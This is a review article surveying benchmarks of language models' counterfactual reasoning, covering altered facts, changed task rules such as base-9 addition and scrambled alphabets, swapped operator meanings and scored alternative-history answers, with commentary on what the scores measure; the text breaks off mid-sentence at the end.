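More reasoning raised scores on both real and invented passages, but it slightly widened the gap between them. OLMo-3-7B-Think outscored the version that doesn't produce long chains of thought by 15.0 points on real passages and 12.6 on invented ones.

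### Altered tables, texts and databases

*Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a benchmark that spreads the altered facts over several sources. Each of its 10,130 questions comes with a table, a text and a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between things. The researchers changed one fact in each source, and a model has to follow the changed facts from one source to the next. They scored both the final answer and the chain of steps. The table gives scores averaged over the six possible orders of the sources.

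| Model | Final answer (exact match) | Chain of steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.2% | 65.1% |
| o3 | 85.0% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 20.5% |

These scores don't show how much the altered facts hurt performance, because the study has no matching questions with unaltered facts. The prompts told models to use only the sources provided, but reading about 8,000 tokens of mixed material (a token is a word or part of one) would be difficult even if all of it were true.

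Some questions also contain internal contradictions. In an example from Chu and colleagues, the altered table has the Japanese athlete Chuhei Nambu winning an Olympic gold medal in the pole vault. The text names Bill Graber of the United States as the winner of that event, and the knowledge graph lists Graber's sporting country as Saint Lucia. The question asks which country the winner competed for, but also describes him as representing the United States. The answer marked correct is Saint Lucia. A model that hesitated might be reacting to these contradictions rather than relying on its memory.

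The scoring of steps is also strict. In this example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached "Saint Lucia" but lost credit because it gave Nambu, not the pole vault, as the item taken from the table.

### Three possible causes

Stored associations are the most direct explanation. When Joishy and colleagues replaced the words in syllogisms with random strings, models did worse than with believable content but better than with unbelievable content. Believable content seems to help models reach the right answer, and unbelievable content seems to hinder them. The dip for half-invented passages in *MemoReason* fits this explanation.

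Yamin and colleagues suggest that training for factual accuracy makes the problem worse. Developers reward chat models for stating facts correctly, which could make the models less likely to reason from a false premise. To examine this, the researchers trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, without such rewards, and then fine-tuned them on counterfactual questions. These models instead quickly learned to repeat whatever the premise named, and they never became good at recognizing an irrelevant premise.

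This contrast is only indirect evidence, because the small models also differed from GPT-5 in size and training data, and had been trained on these questions. Comparing a base model with the chat model made from it would be a better test. The experiment gives some support to the argument in *Better Think Thrice* that models struggle because they learn from factual text. When the researchers mixed counterfactual questions into the original training, the small models came close to 100% on both relevant and irrelevant premises.

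A third possibility is that the prompt doesn't make clear whether the model should answer for the real world or the one described in the premise. In their standard prompt, Yamin and colleagues ask whether one event "logically" causes another given the premise, then invite the model to extrapolate beyond the given context. Their results roughly match those of a model that always answered for the real world, which would do well when the premise was irrelevant or agreed with the facts, and badly when it contradicted them.

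Unclear instructions can't so easily explain the gap on syllogisms, where the prompt told models to consider only whether the conclusion followed, regardless of whether the premises were true. CounterLogic's own questions are less clear, because GPT-4o rewrote them in everyday language and was told to leave out phrases such as "in this context". In one example, the premises are that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. The question is, "Are there any cars that aren't considered vehicles?" The premises imply "yes", but read by itself, the question is about ordinary cars. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, answered "no", but it correctly answered "yes" when the researchers swapped "cars" and "vehicles", which left the logic unchanged.

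Stored associations are therefore the best-supported explanation, at least for models that answer without long reasoning. Ambiguous questions probably account for much of GPT-5's near-chance score. The effect of training for accuracy is still only a plausible guess. Joishy and colleagues' Flag and Reason prompt, in which the model is first asked whether the conclusion is true in reality, is meant to separate what is true from what follows from the premise.

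### Why short everyday questions are easier

Six leading models scored about 90% on IfQA in 2026, although its questions also contradict known facts. Scores are higher here partly because the premise changes less of what the model knows. The question about a shorter Everest, for example, changes one height and leaves the rest of the model's knowledge true and useful. The word "if" also makes it clear that the question is about the imagined world.

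The premise about rain and deserts changes a causal rule instead of a single fact, so the model has to decide without guidance which of rain's other effects still hold. The models also differ, since GPT-5 is older than the six models tested on IfQA in 2026. Finally, an answer of one or two words leaves little room for premise drift, in which a model accepts the premise at first but later returns to real-world assumptions. Wang and colleagues measure this drift in long answers.

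## Do skills carry over when the rules of a task are changed?

In 2023, models did much worse on tasks with changed rules than on the usual versions. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but got fewer than 40% right in base 9. The best newer models lose much less. In 2026, GPT-5.4 solved more than 97% of letter puzzles based on a scrambled alphabet, while GPT-4 had solved about 20% in 2024. Other current models do far worse on the same puzzles. One of the strongest models of 2025 also scored about 30 to 40 points lower on very long programs when the meanings of familiar symbols were swapped.

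### Eleven tasks with one rule altered

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues paired each of 11 tasks with an altered version that calls for the same method. A model with a general method should do about as well on both versions, while one that has mostly memorized the usual version should do worse on the altered one.

In base 10, 35 + 47 is 82. We add 5 + 7 to get twelve, write 2 and carry 1, then add 3 + 4 + 1 to get 8. In base 9, a carry is worth nine instead of ten. Twelve is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1, which gives 83. A model that ignores the instruction to use base 9 will answer 82.

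A low score could also mean that the model had not understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues asked a simpler question about each rule, which they call a counterfactual comprehension check. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 38 is 40, but a model still counting in base 10 would answer 39. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right.

The programming tasks used ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. The expression `"qrstu"[4]` gives "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. Models had to work out what a program returns in one task and write programs in another.

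The chess task was to judge whether a four-move opening is legal when the knights and bishops have swapped starting squares. In ordinary chess, a knight can go from g1 to f3 on the first move. In the altered game, its own pawns block the bishop on g1, and the knight on f1 can reach e3 or g3 but not f3. Half of the openings were legal, so random guessing would score about 50%.

The table gives GPT-4's scores from 2023 on seven of the tasks, with and without zero-shot chain-of-thought.

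| Task | Altered rule | Usual, direct | Altered, direct | Usual, chain-of-thought | Altered, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | base 9 | 100.0% | 23.4% | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out a program's result | lists start at 1 | 58.4% | 18.6% | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Legality of chess openings | knights and bishops swapped | 73.8% | 50.0% | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| SET, a card game | one matching rule reversed | 100.0% | 21.0% | 100.0% | 61.0% |
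| Logic puzzles | premises made false | 93.8% | 74.1% | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Placing objects on a map | north and south swapped | 79.0% | 57.0% | 98.0% | 71.0% |
| Naming a note in a melody | different key | 48.2% | 20.4% | 64.3% | 44.9% |

Scores were lower on every altered version. Chain-of-thought prompting helped with all seven altered tasks but did not eliminate any of the gaps between the altered and original versions. It could also reduce accuracy, as in base 8, where GPT-4's fell from 82.3% to 60.2%.

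The chess result is the clearest case of a model understanding a rule without being able to use it. GPT-4 named the new starting squares correctly every time, yet it judged whether moves were legal no better than chance, or barely better. The ThonPy result is less clear evidence of this gap, because GPT-4 missed about 9% of even the simple check questions with chain-of-thought and 22% without.

GPT-4 scored well above chance on most altered tasks, and models that were stronger on the usual version of a task were generally stronger on the altered one too. Wu and colleagues think a model can combine reasoning and reciting in different proportions, and they don't conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting.

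### Letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet

A longer dispute concerns a kind of puzzle in which a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3 on these and other analogies in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). GPT-3 matched or surpassed people in most settings, and they concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

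Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that such letter puzzles appear on the web and may have been in the training data. They put the alphabet in a random order (x y l k w b f z t n j r q and so on), printed it in the prompt, and had each puzzle move two places along it instead of one. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six puzzle types. It did well only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, which don't require finding a letter that isn't already in the puzzle. The 121 students tested had high accuracy throughout.

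Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied how many letters of the alphabet were out of place, from two to 20, and also tried alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger. The gap between people and GPT-4 was smaller on puzzles with one added complication, such as a longer or reversed string, where people averaged 35.8% and GPT-4 27.1%.

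Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models were failing at counting. A solver has to work out positions in a list to see that a letter has moved two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, and language models of the time were bad at working out positions. The researchers gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

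In one puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the letters' positions, which showed that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17. It then moved f forward two places and correctly answered k w b t.

In the published version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), GPT-4 got 21.7% right without code, and with code its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's. The same code-running system got 22.5% when told not to use code, so the improvement came from running code rather than from another feature of the system. Chain-of-thought alone helped a little but left GPT-4 well behind people. GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time when asked directly how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet.

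This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find and apply the rule once code had supplied the positions. It doesn't show that GPT-4's skill carried over by itself. A model has already learned the order of the ordinary alphabet in training, and the critics argued that its success depended on such familiar material. The code arguably also turned a strange puzzle into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues accept this description but point out that people also often solve an unfamiliar problem by recasting it as one they know.

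Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits in which the solver has to find the pattern in the rows and columns and fill in a blank, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. Counting can't explain this drop either, and GPT-4 had no trouble saying where the blank was. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's accuracy.

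### The same puzzles in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five newer models on Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet puzzles in November 2026. The paper mentions no code tools. The table's first row, included for comparison, comes from the errors listed in the 2024 version of the reply, which covered only 60 puzzles of each kind.

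| Model | Year | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, running code | 2024 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 2026 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2026 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2026 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People averaged 51.5% on the two-letter puzzles in the earlier study. Four of the five models scored higher, and GPT-5.4 made so few errors that scrambling the alphabet can hardly have lowered its score. Long and colleagues didn't test the other four models on the ordinary alphabet, so we don't know how much scrambling lowered their scores.

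Some of the remaining errors may be defensible answers. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, which gives j r q a h. Swapping the second and fourth letters explains the example equally well and gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed all 20 puzzles about repairing a faulty sequence, but 16 of its answers followed some valid alternative rule. These puzzles were also the hardest for several of the 2026 models. With two-letter steps, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of them right and GLM-5.3 got 7%, but Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer.

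The test has also used the same scrambled alphabet since 2023, so newer models may have seen it in training. Webb and colleagues tried a second alphabet in 2024 and found almost no difference for GPT-4. Nobody has published that check for GPT-5.4.

### New meanings for familiar symbols

A scrambled alphabet is unfamiliar, and it also conflicts with the order a model knows. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these two difficulties in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They wrote out the formal rules of a small language based on C and asked 11 models for the final values of a program's variables. In one altered version, common operators exchange meanings, so that "+" subtracts, "*" divides, and ">" means "less than". In the other, the operators keep their meanings but are written as letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen.

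Consider this short program:

```
x = 6;
y = x + 2;
if (y > x) { y = y * 2; }
```

Under the usual rules, y becomes 8, which is greater than 6, so it doubles to 16. Under the swapped rules, y becomes 6 − 2 = 4. The condition now requires y to be less than 6, so it is met, and the last step divides 4 by 2, leaving y as 2.

The table gives scores for 162 short programs written by people, with the rules stated in a notation called K.

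| Model | Usual rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, chain-of-thought | 78% | 2% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain-of-thought | 77% | 8% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with familiar symbols given new meanings than with symbols it hardly knew. The weaker models probably ran the programs as ordinary C, which would give the wrong result for almost any program that uses arithmetic. Misreading the notation is an unlikely cause, because most models matched single rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly. However, when the rules were written in a different, more detailed notation, QwQ-32B's score on swapped meanings fell from 71% to 7%, while o3-mini's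 rose from 41% to 63%.

The swap hurt even Gemini 2.5 Pro more when programs were longer. In the K notation, its score fell by 3 points on programs written by people, which typically have 19 lines, by 9 points on programs of about 106 lines that a language model had translated, and by 43 points (from 69% to 26%) on machine-generated programs of about 794 lines. One plausible reason is that a longer program gives a model more chances to read a "+" in the usual way, and one such mistake can make the final result wrong. This would be much like premise drift.

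*Exploring the question "Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning..."*, a November 2026 article from the research institute CosmicAI, describes the ability to follow supplied rules as rare and largely unsolved. It reports that only Gemini 2.5 Pro was reliable across all three of the study's tasks. "Reliable" overstates Gemini's performance on the hardest task, writing out every step of a program's execution, where its best score was 35%. Altering the rules didn't lower its scores there, so the difficulty was producing a long and exact record. "Largely unsolved" may also be out of date, since all 11 models in the study are from 2025 or earlier.

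*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, a workshop paper from October 2026, notes that such demanding tasks leave the models' limit unclear. It proposes an easier task, in which a model only predicts whether a program will finish or stop with an error and, if there is an error, which rule the program broke.

### Are larger models worse at dropping the old rule?

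Larger models have usually learned the ordinary meanings of words and symbols more thoroughly, which might make those meanings harder to override. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, call the persistence of old meanings "semantic inertia". They studied it with *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose rules are blocks of text that the player can rearrange. A wall normally stops the player, but if the blocks spell "Wall is You", the player controls the wall.

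The study gave models 45 situations from such levels and compared the probabilities of two possible next words, one that fits the stated rule and one that fits the usual meaning:

ΔP = P(word that fits the rule) − P(word that fits the usual meaning)

A negative ΔP means that the model favors the usual meaning over the new one. When the rules were written in ordinary English, Llama 3 70B had a ΔP of −0.18 and showed stronger inertia than the 8-billion-parameter version. When the rules were written as computer code, the 70B model's ΔP rose to +0.29, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that English wording activates the old associations and code suppresses them.

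Wu and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in 2023. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 placed objects on an ordinary map more accurately than Google's PaLM-2 (98% against 84%). When east and west were swapped, GPT-4 fell to 23%, but PaLM-2 still scored 80%.

Neither result means that stronger models are generally worse at following new rules. Xu and colleagues used older models and measured only the probability of the very next word, so the models could not reason before answering. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' study, where reasoning models could work through the program first, the strongest models handled swapped meanings best. The rules in that study were fully formal, yet most models still treated "+" as addition, so presenting a task as code is not enough by itself. The code in *Code over Words* may have helped because it replaced everyday words with assignments that had no strong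 associations, or because it stated the consequences of each rule more explicitly.

### Is the altered task simply harder?

Changing a rule can make a task harder for anyone. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 needs an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. A musician asked to name a note from a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key first and then convert it, which adds a step. If the changed version is harder in itself, a lower score on it is weak evidence of memorization.

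Two of their comparisons avoid this problem. Swapping north and south is geometrically just as difficult as swapping east and west, but GPT-4 with chain-of-thought got 71% after the first swap and 23% after the second. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first is more familiar because some programming tools measure height downward from the top of the screen. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 82.3% of its sums right in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Base 8 is much more common in computing, though its arithmetic is no easier.

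Both comparisons suggest that models do better on versions of a task they saw more often in training. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped by the problem they are trained to solve* (2024) found the same pattern when GPT-4 decoded simple ciphers. Step-by-step prompts raised its accuracy, but it still did better on the more common versions of the task.

People depend on practice too, and most adults would be slow and careless in base 9. Wu and colleagues did not test people on their tasks, but they expect that a person with enough time would get the sums right. If so, a fair test of a model also has to allow it time. GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% after it saw 16 worked examples, still below its 99.9% in base 10. GPT-5.4's score on the one-letter puzzles rose from 89.3% at its lowest reasoning effort to 99.2% at its highest. At least part of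 the gap therefore depends on how much help a model gets or how much reasoning it does, not only on whether it has a general method.

The letter puzzles do have human scores, which suggest that scrambling the alphabet doesn't make the task much harder for everyone. Hodel and West also found that people did better than GPT-3, but they warn against reading too much into comparisons between people and models. Adults would probably beat children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy.

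Nearly all the models in Thimmaiah and colleagues' study did better when a new rule used letters from an ancient script than when it used "+" and "*". Models have had less practice with those letters, so lack of practice can't fully explain why changed rules are harder. What a model has practiced can also interfere with a new rule, in the same way that false premises interfere with reasoning in logic puzzles.

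### A new rule is not yet a counterfactual

The altered tasks in Wu and colleagues' study change how the world works and then pose a new problem in it, so a sum in base 9 requires no abduction. Wu and colleagues distinguish these tasks from questions such as those in CRASS, which ask how a different event would have turned out in a world that otherwise works as usual.

Some altered tasks don't require a model to reason under the new rule. Wu and colleagues made the premises of their logic puzzles false by replacing words, for example by turning a puzzle about dogs into one about headphones. A model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and solve the original puzzle without reasoning from a false premise. They suspect this is partly why scores on the altered puzzles were so high. ThonPy is harder to translate back, because subtracting 1 from every number in brackets would give wrong results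 for Python's dictionaries, which look items up by key instead of by position.

These tasks test whether a model can keep to an altered assumption over many steps, which longer counterfactual questions also require. A small change would turn the addition problem into a counterfactual question. Suppose a pupil adds 35 and 47 in base 10 and writes 72. What would the pupil have written if the exercise had been in base 9? We can infer from the 72 that the pupil forgot to carry. With the same mistake in base 9, the pupil would have written 73. A model that can add in base 9 but can't reproduce the pupil's mistake would answer 83.

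## How sound are long answers about alternative histories, technologies and policies?

Most questions about how history might have gone have no single right answer. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues put 220 such questions to six leading models, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100. Half of that score depends on whether an answer states its causal links clearly, regardless of whether the links are true. Research on real policies provides firmer answers for comparison. In a 2026 test based on 40 published findings, models chose the right direction of change 69% of the time, although the wording of the questions may explain some of the errors.

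### Why there is no single gold answer

One answer to "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" might predict that the mobile internet would have spread more slowly, and another that other portable devices would have taken over. Both are reasonable because the premise doesn't say why smartphones failed. If they had been too expensive, a cheaper device could have replaced them, but if mobile networks had stayed slow, other portable devices wouldn't have worked well either.

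The answer to a counterfactual can also depend on how its premise came about. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) gives the example of a breakfast with no oatmeal in the kitchen. If the children had finished the oatmeal, Virmajoki would have eaten bread. If nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. Virmajoki's solution is to remove only the oatmeal and leave everything else unchanged, much like an intervention in Pearl's sense. This works for one breakfast, but removing smartphones would affect so many things that nobody could trace all the consequences.

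Nobody can rerun history to test a historical what-if. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, argues that it is therefore only as convincing as the logic and evidence that connect its premise to its consequence. For example, former Kennedy officials maintained that Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been tougher beforehand. Later Soviet evidence suggested that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve and sent the missiles secretly for that reason. This evidence undermined the officials' claim, even though we can't observe a world with a tougher Kennedy.

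Readers can find some faults in a counterfactual argument without any new evidence. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century without railroads. He based this partly on the assumption that the internal combustion engine would have arrived earlier. Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars 50 years early should predict railroads too, which contradicts the premise that there were none.

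Virmajoki takes this example from Tetlock and Belkin, who proposed six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments in 1996. A good argument makes clear what changes and what follows, and uses principles that are consistent with each other and with the premise. It alters as few historical facts as possible, and its principles fit established theory and the statistics, and have implications researchers can test elsewhere. Virmajoki disputes some of these criteria, arguing, for instance, that a far-fetched premise can still reveal a real cause.

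### How WhatIfBench scores an answer

Wang and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models in their benchmark, WhatIfBench. They collected 611 questions from websites such as xkcd's *What If* and AlternateHistory, and kept 220 after review and rewriting. Of the 220, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 combine the two. Each model received each question with a short instruction to answer carefully and directly.

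GPT-5.4 then graded every answer in three stages:

1. It divided the answer into short claims and drew arrows between related ones, producing a graph. Only arrows for a cause, condition, result or consequence count toward the score.
2. It looked at each of those arrows separately and decided whether the answer explicitly states the link.
3. It gave the answer a mark from 1 to 10 on each criterion in a rubric (a marking guide) written for that question.

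The process score is the share of causal links that pass the second stage. If E is the set of causal links, and s(e) is 1 when link e passes and 0 when it fails, then

process score = (1 / |E|) · Σ s(e)

An answer with no causal links gets 0. The rubric score is the total of the marks divided by the highest possible total. With n criteria and a mark of Sⱼ on criterion j,

rubric score = (1 / 10n) · Σ Sⱼ

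The final score is the average of the two.

One question asks what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. The printed answer predicts a modest military benefit and a larger effect on women's status. Take four links that a parser might draw from it:

| Possible link | Does the answer state it? | s(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Women join combat units, so more pilots are available. | yes | 1 |
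| Women fly well in combat, so people question the belief that combat is for men. | yes | 1 |
| Women have combat records, so the military can't easily end their roles after the war. | yes | 1 |
| The military kept women out of combat, so it did not give them full military status. | no, it only mentions both facts | 0 |

These four links would give a process score of 3/4, or 0.75. The published rubric marks for this answer are 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5, so its rubric score is 25/50 = 0.50. The final score would be (0.75 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.625, which the benchmark reports as 62.5.

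Because the lowest mark is 1, even a useless answer gets a rubric score of 10 out of 100. Answers that just restated the question averaged 6.0 overall.

### Results for six models

| Model | Science, process | Science, rubric | History, process | History, rubric | Final score, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 64.0 | 57.4 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 52.0 | 59.1 |
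| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 55.8 | 49.5 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 48.3 | 49.4 | 43.2 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 52.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 52.0 |

Four smaller models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, scored between 40.8 and 44.4.

Every model did better on science than on history. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the more stable mechanisms in science, since physical laws are easier to apply than patterns in how governments and crowds behave. But the gap averages 13.6 points in the process score and only 3.8 in the rubric score. Writing style could produce the same pattern, because an answer about a planet's orbit naturally goes step by step, while an answer about an empire often lists several influences without saying what each one caused. When a prompt asked for causal steps, GPT-5.5's process score was higher on history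 than on science, which is hard to explain if history is simply harder for it.

### Premise drift and causal gaps

Wang and colleagues also labeled the faults in every answer with a final score below 60. One fault is premise drift, where an answer stops following its premise. For example, an answer about a world without smartphones might later describe commuters checking maps on their phones. Another is a causal gap, where an answer leaves a causal link unsupported or skips a necessary step between events. An answer can have both faults.

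These rates cover only the weak answers, and stronger models have fewer of those. Each model's percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers, so the number of weak answers it gave can be estimated. The last two columns use these estimates to express the faults as a share of all 220 answers.

| Model | Answers below 60 (inferred) | Premise drift, weak answers | Causal gap, weak answers | Premise drift, all answers | Causal gap, all answers |
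|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 14.5% | 49.3% | at least 4.5% | at least 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 109 | 30.3% | 60.6% | at least 15.0% | at least 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 134 | 38.8% | 61.9% | at least 23.6% | at least 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 138 | 35.5% | 70.3% | at least 22.3% | at least 44.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 152 | 38.8% | 59.9% | at least 26.8% | at least 41.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 158 | 38.6% | 66.5% | at least 27.7% | at least 47.7% |

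The true rates could be higher, because nobody labeled the better answers. The rubric judge must keep the average mark at 6 or below if an answer drifts from the premise, but an answer with clearly stated links could still get a final score above 60.

Across all answers, GLM-5.1 drifted about six times as often as GPT-5.5. Among weak answers alone, the ratio was less than three, so looking only at those answers understates GPT-5.5's advantage.

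Causal gaps were the most common fault for every model, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly in how they structure their reasoning. That conclusion partly reflects their method, because they assigned the fault labels using the scores and the judge's comments. Unsupported links lower the process score, so an answer that scores badly on process is also likely to get the "causal gap" label.

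### What the scores measure

The process judge must ignore outside knowledge. If an answer states that without smartphones most people would have forgotten how to read, because screens keep literacy alive, that link should pass despite being absurd, since it is stated plainly. A true link should fail if the reader has to infer it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the process score doesn't measure whether a causal claim is true in the real world. The rubric can penalize factual errors, so truth has some influence on the final score.

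The process score is an odd measure even of clarity. In the first stage, GPT-5.4 is instructed to include only links that the answer states. If it did this perfectly, every link would pass the second stage and every model would score 100. Human auditors found 89% to 92% of the links in the graphs valid, yet the six models' average process scores are only 54 to 66. The likely reason is that the second-stage judge applies a much stricter standard than the auditors did. It is instructed to reject a link unless nearby text provides enough evidence for it. A low process score may therefore mean that the second stage requires links to be stated more explicitly than the first does.

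A different weakness of the rubric is that the model being tested doesn't see it. The answer about female pilots got only 3 out of 10 on the first criterion because it did not explain how the United States would have come to allow them, which the question didn't ask for. *CoBe*, the test of rewritten scenarios, counted it as an error when a model changed earlier events to explain the premise. The pilots answer also lost marks for not discussing Soviet women pilots. Such an answer may be less complete than an expert's, but that doesn't mean its reasoning is bad.

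The automatic grades agree fairly well with human grades. For final scores, the correlation between automatic and human grades was 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters. The automatic grade for an answer differed from the human one by 5.9 points on average, while two human grades differed by 3.7. These results support using the automatic grades to compare models over many questions more than relying on the grade of any single answer.

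GPT-5.4, the original judge, might favor other GPT models, so Wang and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking of the six models did not change, and no final score moved by more than 1.6 points. Sonnet scored GPT-5.5 slightly higher than GPT-5.4 had, and Claude Opus 4.7 slightly lower, so favoritism probably does not explain the ranking. But both judges followed the same rules, so the second grading would repeat any fault in those rules.

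### Questions with an answer from real policies

Economists can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a policy by comparing people or places it affected with similar ones it did not. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) used 40 published findings of this kind to test two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Each model answered a question about each finding ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials.

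The study classifies findings as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. One counter-intuitive finding is that parents picked up their children late more often after a daycare introduced fines for lateness. The fine apparently turned a moral obligation into a service that parents could pay for.

The models' accuracy was 98.7% on the 14 cases with a yes/no question. The other 26 cases were about whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy, and accuracy on them was 69.3%. GPT-5.2 did far better than the rest, with 94.3% on these 26 cases and 96.3% overall. GPT-4.1 scored 51.7% and 67.6%.

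The prompt made a large difference.

| Prompt | All 40 cases | 26 directional cases | 8 counter-intuitive directional cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured list of causes and confounders | 96.1% | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 95.5% | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Plain question | 80.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| "Experienced econometrician" role | 68.6% | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Analysts who see no effect | 57.1% | 34.2% | 41.6% |

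The last prompt mentions analysts who think the policy made no meaningful difference. The study calls this a false consensus, although the prompt refers only to "some analysts". This prompt cut directional accuracy to about the level of random guessing among the three answers.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy over the plain question by 26.7 points on obvious directional cases but by only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. The study calls this a chain-of-thought paradox and suggests that a model's first intuition anchors its later reasoning, so writing out the steps only partly corrects a wrong intuition.

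### Does intuition explain the errors?

The choice of cases exaggerates some of these results. The right answer to all 14 yes/no questions is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. "No significant change" is never the right answer to the 26 directional cases, so the prompt about skeptical analysts always pushed models toward the wrong answer. This may also have hurt results with the econometrician prompt, since 65% of its errors were "no significant change", an answer a cautious expert might often give.

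Averaged over all prompts, models got 69.0% of the counter-intuitive directional cases right and 68.2% of the obvious ones, so counter-intuitive findings don't seem to be the main problem. There were only eight counter-intuitive cases, and models scored 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on laws that let people carry concealed handguns. They must have averaged about 79% on the other six, which is better than on the obvious cases.

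The published averages also imply that models asked the plain question got only 70% to 73% of the obvious cases right. The likely explanation is that the questions are easy to misread, since models probably know that an anti-smoking program reduces smoking. California's program reduced smoking, so the gold answer to what would have happened without it is "increase". A model will answer "decrease" if it reports the program's effect, or if it takes the question to be about change over time, because smoking was already falling and would have kept falling more slowly without the program. When the gold answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were indeed "decrease".

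Chain-of-thought raised accuracy on obvious cases to at least 96%, possibly because it gives a model a chance to identify what the question asks. Accuracy on counter-intuitive cases reached only 83.8%, so a real difference remains when models reason at length. But there were only eight counter-intuitive cases, so that accuracy is equivalent to getting just 1.3 of them wrong every time.

Both of the hardest cases also have debatable gold answers. In the daycare case, the gold answer is "decrease", because there would have been less lateness without the fine. But "no significant change" is also a sensible answer, since parents would presumably have gone on collecting their children as before. In the handgun case, researchers still disagree about whether the laws increase violent crime, as He acknowledges.

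The statistical analysis doesn't settle the matter. It models the log-odds of a correct answer using the model, the prompt and the intuitiveness of the case, plus a separate adjustment for each case. The variance of those adjustments is 6.706. The usual formula for the share of remaining variation that lies between cases gives

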